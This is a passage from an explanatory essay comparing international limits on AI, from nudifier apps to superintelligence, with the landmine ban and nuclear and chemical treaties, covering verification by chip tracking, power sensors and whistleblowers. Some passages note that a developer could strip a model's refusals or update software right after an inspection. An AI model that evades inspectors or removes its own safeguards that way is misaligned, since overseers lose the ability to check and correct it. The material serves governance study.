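Supporters of safeguards answer that independent testing can address this without a ban. For example, SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra led OpenAI to repair the model's refusals before release. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to embed evaluators from several organisations in the company, with access comparable to its internal risk teams', to verify safety practices and report incidents. This would improve on self-assessment,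 but Anthropic could still end the arrangement. An evaluator with a legal right to inspect, and a regulator prepared to act on an unfavourable report, would be a stronger alternative to a ban.

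## Whether the landmine comparison holds for AI

The comparison with mines works fairly well for narrow uses of AI, such as apps that undress people in photographs, and badly for superintelligence. Such an app harms particular people, as a mine does, so each developer who gives one up reduces the harm. If a system is powerful enough to cause a global disaster, one reckless developer could cause it even if all the others gave the system up. Most of the capabilities that governments argue about, including cyberattack and autonomous weapons, fall between these two.

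| Factor | Anti-personnel mines | Nudifier apps | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear definition | Yes | Mostly | No |
| Outsiders can spot a breach | Mostly | Mostly, since apps need customers | Only if it needs large data centres |
| Substitutes | Partial | Hardly needed | Today's models, for some purposes |
| Identifiable victims | Many | Many | None yet |
| Unequal access | Timers favoured richer armies | Little | Very expensive to build, cheap to copy |
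| A ban needs the leading powers | No | No | Probably |

### Drawing a clear line

The 1997 treaty defines an anti-personnel mine by what sets it off, which an expert can usually tell by examining the fuze. AI has no such feature. Scharre and Lamberth write that "no AI" lacks the clarity of "no gas", and compare such a ban to late 19th-century armies promising to do without industrialisation. They think governments can still ban particular military uses of AI, just as they banned poison gas without banning chemistry.

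The mine and cluster munition treaties look simple partly because their drafters put the complicated exceptions in the definitions. Scharre and Lamberth think this works only for weapons that already exist, since nobody can predict the details of a new technology. For new weapons they recommend a ban based on intent, like the one on lasers designed to blind.

A ban based on intent suits nudifier apps, which have an obvious purpose, but it suits superintelligence less well, because a developer might build a dangerously capable system while trying to build a slightly better assistant. *Article I* of the draft treaty on the website for *If Anyone Builds It*, a book by two leaders of MIRI, therefore also bans activities that "materially advance toward" superintelligence. That could cover a great deal of ordinary AI research, just as an equivalent clause in the mine treaty might have covered research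 on fuzes.

### Victims, substitutes and access

*From Landmines to Algorithms* (Kamnerdrat, 2026) compares the landmine campaign with the one against autonomous weapons, which began in 2013. By 1997 doctors and aid workers had years of evidence about what mines did to people, but opponents could dismiss the later campaign as futuristic because the harm it warned of had not yet happened. The later campaign also had internal disputes, as its leaders pressed technical experts to talk about civilians instead of arms races. France and Britain had broken with the United States over mines, but by early 2026 no permanent member of the Security Council had done the same over autonomous weapons.

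Military AI may now have victims, but it is hard to prove that AI was to blame. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli strikes on Iran, a missile destroyed a school in Minab. Iranian authorities recorded 168 deaths, more than 110 of them children. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera et al., 2026) cites a Military Times investigation into the likely cause, which found that an AI targeting system had used old data that still listed the school as a military compound. Old data can mislead human analysts too, so the strike is weaker evidence against AI than a mine injury is against mines.

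AI-generated sexual images are a closer match to landmines, because the Grok scandal that led to the EU's ban had real victims. Superintelligence has not harmed anyone yet, and if its critics are right, waiting until it does could mean acting too late.

Whether substitutes are available also depends on how narrow a ban is. Armies could replace some mines with Claymores fired by a soldier, and a biologist may be able to manage with a model that lacks information about weapons. Substitutes are harder to find in cyber defence, because finding a flaw to fix it takes much the same skill as finding it to attack. In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2026) sees no close military or economic substitute for AI as a whole.

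Access to AI is unequal in a different way from access to mines. Almost any army could buy a basic mine, but poor armies couldn't afford the timers. Training a leading AI model costs more than most countries could pay, while copying the finished model costs almost nothing. Few developers therefore have to agree at first, but many more may have to agree later because models are so cheap to copy.

Rivals may also see any limit as an attempt to put them at a disadvantage. The Baruch Plan of 1946 was an American proposal to put nuclear technology under international control. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, reports that one explanation for the plan's failure is that the Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) say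 they believe that China wants limits on AI because it is behind, and that it would cheat while the United States complied. A limit that each side expects to favour the other will be hard to negotiate, even if both are worried about the technology.

### Why a ban without the leading powers might not work

The mine ban did good even though China, Russia and the United States did not join, because mines harm people near where they are laid. When a member clears its fields and destroys its stocks, its farmers are safer whatever Russia does. An AI capability that could cause global harm is different, because the safety of people in every country depends on the least careful developer.

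To illustrate the difference with made-up numbers, suppose ten developers could each cause a global disaster over the next decade. The chance is 10% for each of the two leaders and 0.5% for each of the eight followers, and the chances are independent.

| Who stops | Calculation | Chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1 − 0.9² × 0.995⁸ | 22% |
| The eight followers | 1 − 0.9² | 19% |
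| The two leaders | 1 − 0.995⁸ | 4% |
| The two leaders, but the followers catch up | 1 − 0.9⁸ | 57% |

A ban that only the leaders accept helps a great deal until the followers catch up, and then the danger could be worse than before. If only the followers accept it, the ban barely helps. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues, without giving numbers, that for some risks a country that complies alone could put itself at a disadvantage and do little to reduce the danger.

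A partial ban might still work if its members controlled something that every developer needs. Scharre and Lamberth point out that in 2020 the United States cut the Chinese company Huawei off from advanced chips made in Taiwan by restricting the use of American equipment to make them. Countries that supply chips or chipmaking machines could do the same to developers outside a treaty. This approach wouldn't have worked for mines, since a small workshop can make one. But countries cut off from a technology work harder to produce their own.

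Members would also worry about outsiders, as Finland and Poland worried about Russia. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers what should happen if a country outside the treaty obtained enough chips to match the members. Finke recommends letting members withdraw at four months' notice, because the fastest construction of a leading AI data centre so far took about that long. The mine ban requires six months' notice and does not let a country leave during a war.

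Whether an AI treaty could hold depends partly on what governments believe. Dasdan distinguishes a prisoner's dilemma from a trust dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each government does better by racing, whatever the others do, so a treaty needs penalties. In a trust dilemma, each would rather hold back as long as the others do, so reliable inspection might be enough. Researchers disagree about which dilemma describes the race to build advanced AI.

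*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that any government that understood the threat would want to join a ban, out of fear for its own people's lives. This would be right if every government believed that superintelligence would kill everyone. But a single government confident that it could control the system would still have a reason to race, and the others would then have to stop it.

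### What inspectors could check

Arms control has usually depended on things that outsiders can see or count. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, for example, banned one of two Soviet missiles that looked identical. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads, and says that no comparable measurement can show in advance whether an AI system will do harm.

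Large computing facilities are much easier to inspect than a model's behaviour. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking AI chips from the few factories that make them, which looks more effective than searching for secret data centres. Countries would declare where their chips are, and inspectors would visit to check a random sample.

Inspectors can detect missing chips without checking every one. If a data centre declares 10,000 chips and its owner has secretly moved 100 of them, inspectors who look for 300 of the declared chips, chosen at random, have about a 95% chance of finding that at least one is missing. But counting chips does not reveal what they are computing.

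Baker and colleagues describe six ways to find that out, for projects that use thousands of chips for months:

- Security features inside the chips could record what they do.
- Separate devices could intercept the data that passes between chips.
- Sensors could measure power use and compare it with the declared work.
- Whistleblowers could report violations.
- Inspectors could interview staff.
- Intelligence agencies could look for hidden projects.

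The first three need much more research, and until then a determined government could probably get around them. Whistleblower programmes could start almost immediately, and there is some historical reason to take them seriously. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024) describes how defectors exposed the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons and how an opposition group exposed Iran's hidden nuclear work in 2002.

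The draft treaty in MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* requires owners to switch off their chips if inspectors cannot get enough assurance that the chips are not doing banned work. This puts the burden of proof on the owner, as a conditional prohibition does.

Checking the model itself is harder. Scharre and Lamberth warn that a government could update its software as soon as the inspectors left. OpenAI repaired GPT-6.2 Astra's refusals in about a week, and a developer could remove a model's refusals just as quickly after an inspection.

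Dodge and Hochberg conclude that verification is impossible, in a section that they say an AI model largely wrote. They point out that a single model can draft a legal brief and help with a phishing campaign, and that an inspector would see no difference. This is a strong objection to rules about how people use AI, but a weaker one to limits on training, which needs large numbers of physical chips. The article itself lists chipmaking tools and electricity among the means of slowing a rival.

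Even perfect inspection can only show whether a developer followed the rule. Baker and colleagues stress that someone must separately work out whether a limit on computation, or a maximum test score, makes anyone safer.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reports no known major failures in the strongest nuclear inspection systems, although undiscovered violations would not appear in the record. An earlier system concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed secret ones, and Iraq came close to building a bomb despite inspections. Because all the strongest systems grew out of weaker ones, Baker recommends starting with limited inspections of AI chips and developing methods that protect commercial secrets.

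Political conditions are less encouraging. Wan and colleagues examined 128 arms control treaties and found that nearly 40% had no oversight. Governments made 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. The mine ban has operated without routine inspections, but a secret store of mines can do only limited damage before somebody finds it.

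### Better precedents than mines

Many writers prefer to compare AI with nuclear or chemical weapons. Fujimoto and Benz choose nuclear weapons because the danger is similar in size and because hostile superpowers learned to check on each other. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) considers the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention the strongest models, since both combine legal duties with international inspection.

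The chemical weapons treaty is the closest in form to an AI ban. It has 193 members, including the United States, China and Russia, and it forbids the weapons while allowing a huge civilian industry to continue. But chemical weapons were easier to give up, because armies had conventional weapons that served most of the same purposes.

The nuclear non-proliferation treaty covers a more valuable weapon than landmines, but it let five countries keep theirs. According to one study that Hatz reviews, the treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the weapons from spreading. The treaty's supporters could also offer help with nuclear energy to countries that gave up nuclear weapons. Wasil and colleagues suggest sharing safe uses of AI in the same way.

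A further difference, which may matter more, is that AI has no obvious point at which more capability stops being useful, according to an excerpt in AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*. Once a country can be sure of striking back after a nuclear attack, additional warheads add little, so it gives up little by accepting a limit on their number. A country that accepts a limit on AI may instead give up more each year.

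None of these treaties is a precedent for banning such a valuable technology before anyone has built it. In 1899 governments banned gas-filled projectiles in advance, but Germany exploited a loophole in the First World War by releasing gas from canisters. Governments banned the use of gas in war more broadly in 1925 and banned the weapons themselves in 1993. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty came 23 years after Hiroshima. Some advance bans have held, such as the one on military bases on the moon, but Scharre and Lamberth observe that such bans have succeeded only where the military value was low. Dasdan compares AI with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons on eight factors and judges it less favourable on most, though these are one author's assessments and not measurements.

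The lack of a precedent is a reason for doubt, but it does not prove that a ban would fail. Inspections of nuclear sites had no precedent either when governments accepted them. In 1960 John F. Kennedy warned that as many as 20 countries might have nuclear weapons within four years, and only nine have them today.

An AI treaty might also need a provision for ending once it has achieved its purpose. Finke surveyed agreements on weapons and the environment and found none with such a provision. A ban on mines can last for ever without much loss, but a ban on superintelligence could deprive people of large benefits if researchers learned to build it safely. Finke therefore suggests a fixed period, after which a new organisation would set the conditions for relaxing the limits.

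Other writers recommend starting with smaller agreements. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* favours restraints that help a country even if its rivals ignore them, such as stopping its own weapons from escalating a conflict without permission. Wan and colleagues want willing governments to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons outside the CCW, with a deadline and majority voting, as they did for cluster munitions. This approach suits autonomous weapons better than superintelligence because each army that gives up such a weapon reduces the danger to civilians.

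### Two opposite lessons from mines

The history of landmines only partly supports the view that governments and manufacturers offer safety features to avoid a ban. The United States began making self-destruct mechanisms in 1978, long before anyone campaigned for a ban, and it still requires them in all its mines even though it does not intend to join one. But late in the Oslo talks, American negotiators dropped the condition that mines packed with anti-tank mines had to self-destruct, so they evidently cared more about keeping the mines than about the safety feature.

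A feature can protect people even if its owner offers it for selfish reasons. The motive matters mainly because it helps predict whether the owner will keep the feature once a ban looks unlikely. For AI, the selfish reading would gain support if companies weakened their safeguards whenever the threat of regulation receded, or offered voluntary measures while opposing inspectors and penalties. It would lose support if they kept expensive safeguards that no law required and let outsiders with legal powers check them. The evidence so far is mixed. Anthropic dropped its 2023 promise not to train more capable models without adequate safeguards, but OpenAI stopped its most advanced training for 11 days when no law required it to.

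The opposite reading is that a standard powerful states accept protects more people than a ban they reject. This could have been true for mines, since China, India, Russia and the United States all accepted the CCW's 1996 standard, and mines that meet its reliability limits leave over 99% less danger behind than persistent ones. But the standard let armies keep laying persistent mines in guarded areas, and there were no inspections. Scharre's 2018 book, excerpted in the AI Safety Fundamentals collection, lists the CCW's mine rules among those with a poor record.

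The ban has done better. More than 55 million mines have been destroyed, and even some countries that never joined have stopped producing them. This comparison somewhat overstates the ban's effect, because the countries that joined were the ones most willing to give up mines. Governments also did not have to choose between the two agreements, since they could accept both.

The case for a standard is stronger for AI capabilities that could cause global harm, because a ban without the leading developers might achieve little. The best evidence for it would be a fall in serious incidents, even as models became more capable, after those developers had accepted a common standard with inspectors who could stop a release. If companies wrote a standard that merely described what they already did, or relaxed it each time a new model reached the limit, it would have the same weakness as the 1996 rules.

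The EU's new law offers a smaller test of both readings. It bans nudifier apps but allows general image generators that have adequate safeguards. If general generators came to produce as few abusive images as the banned apps, safeguards would look like a good alternative to a ban. If developers also adopted the European safeguards in other countries, a partial ban would have protected people beyond the countries it covers, as the mine ban did. To find out, researchers will need to trace images to the tools that made them, because people who lose access to a banned app may switch to a general generator.
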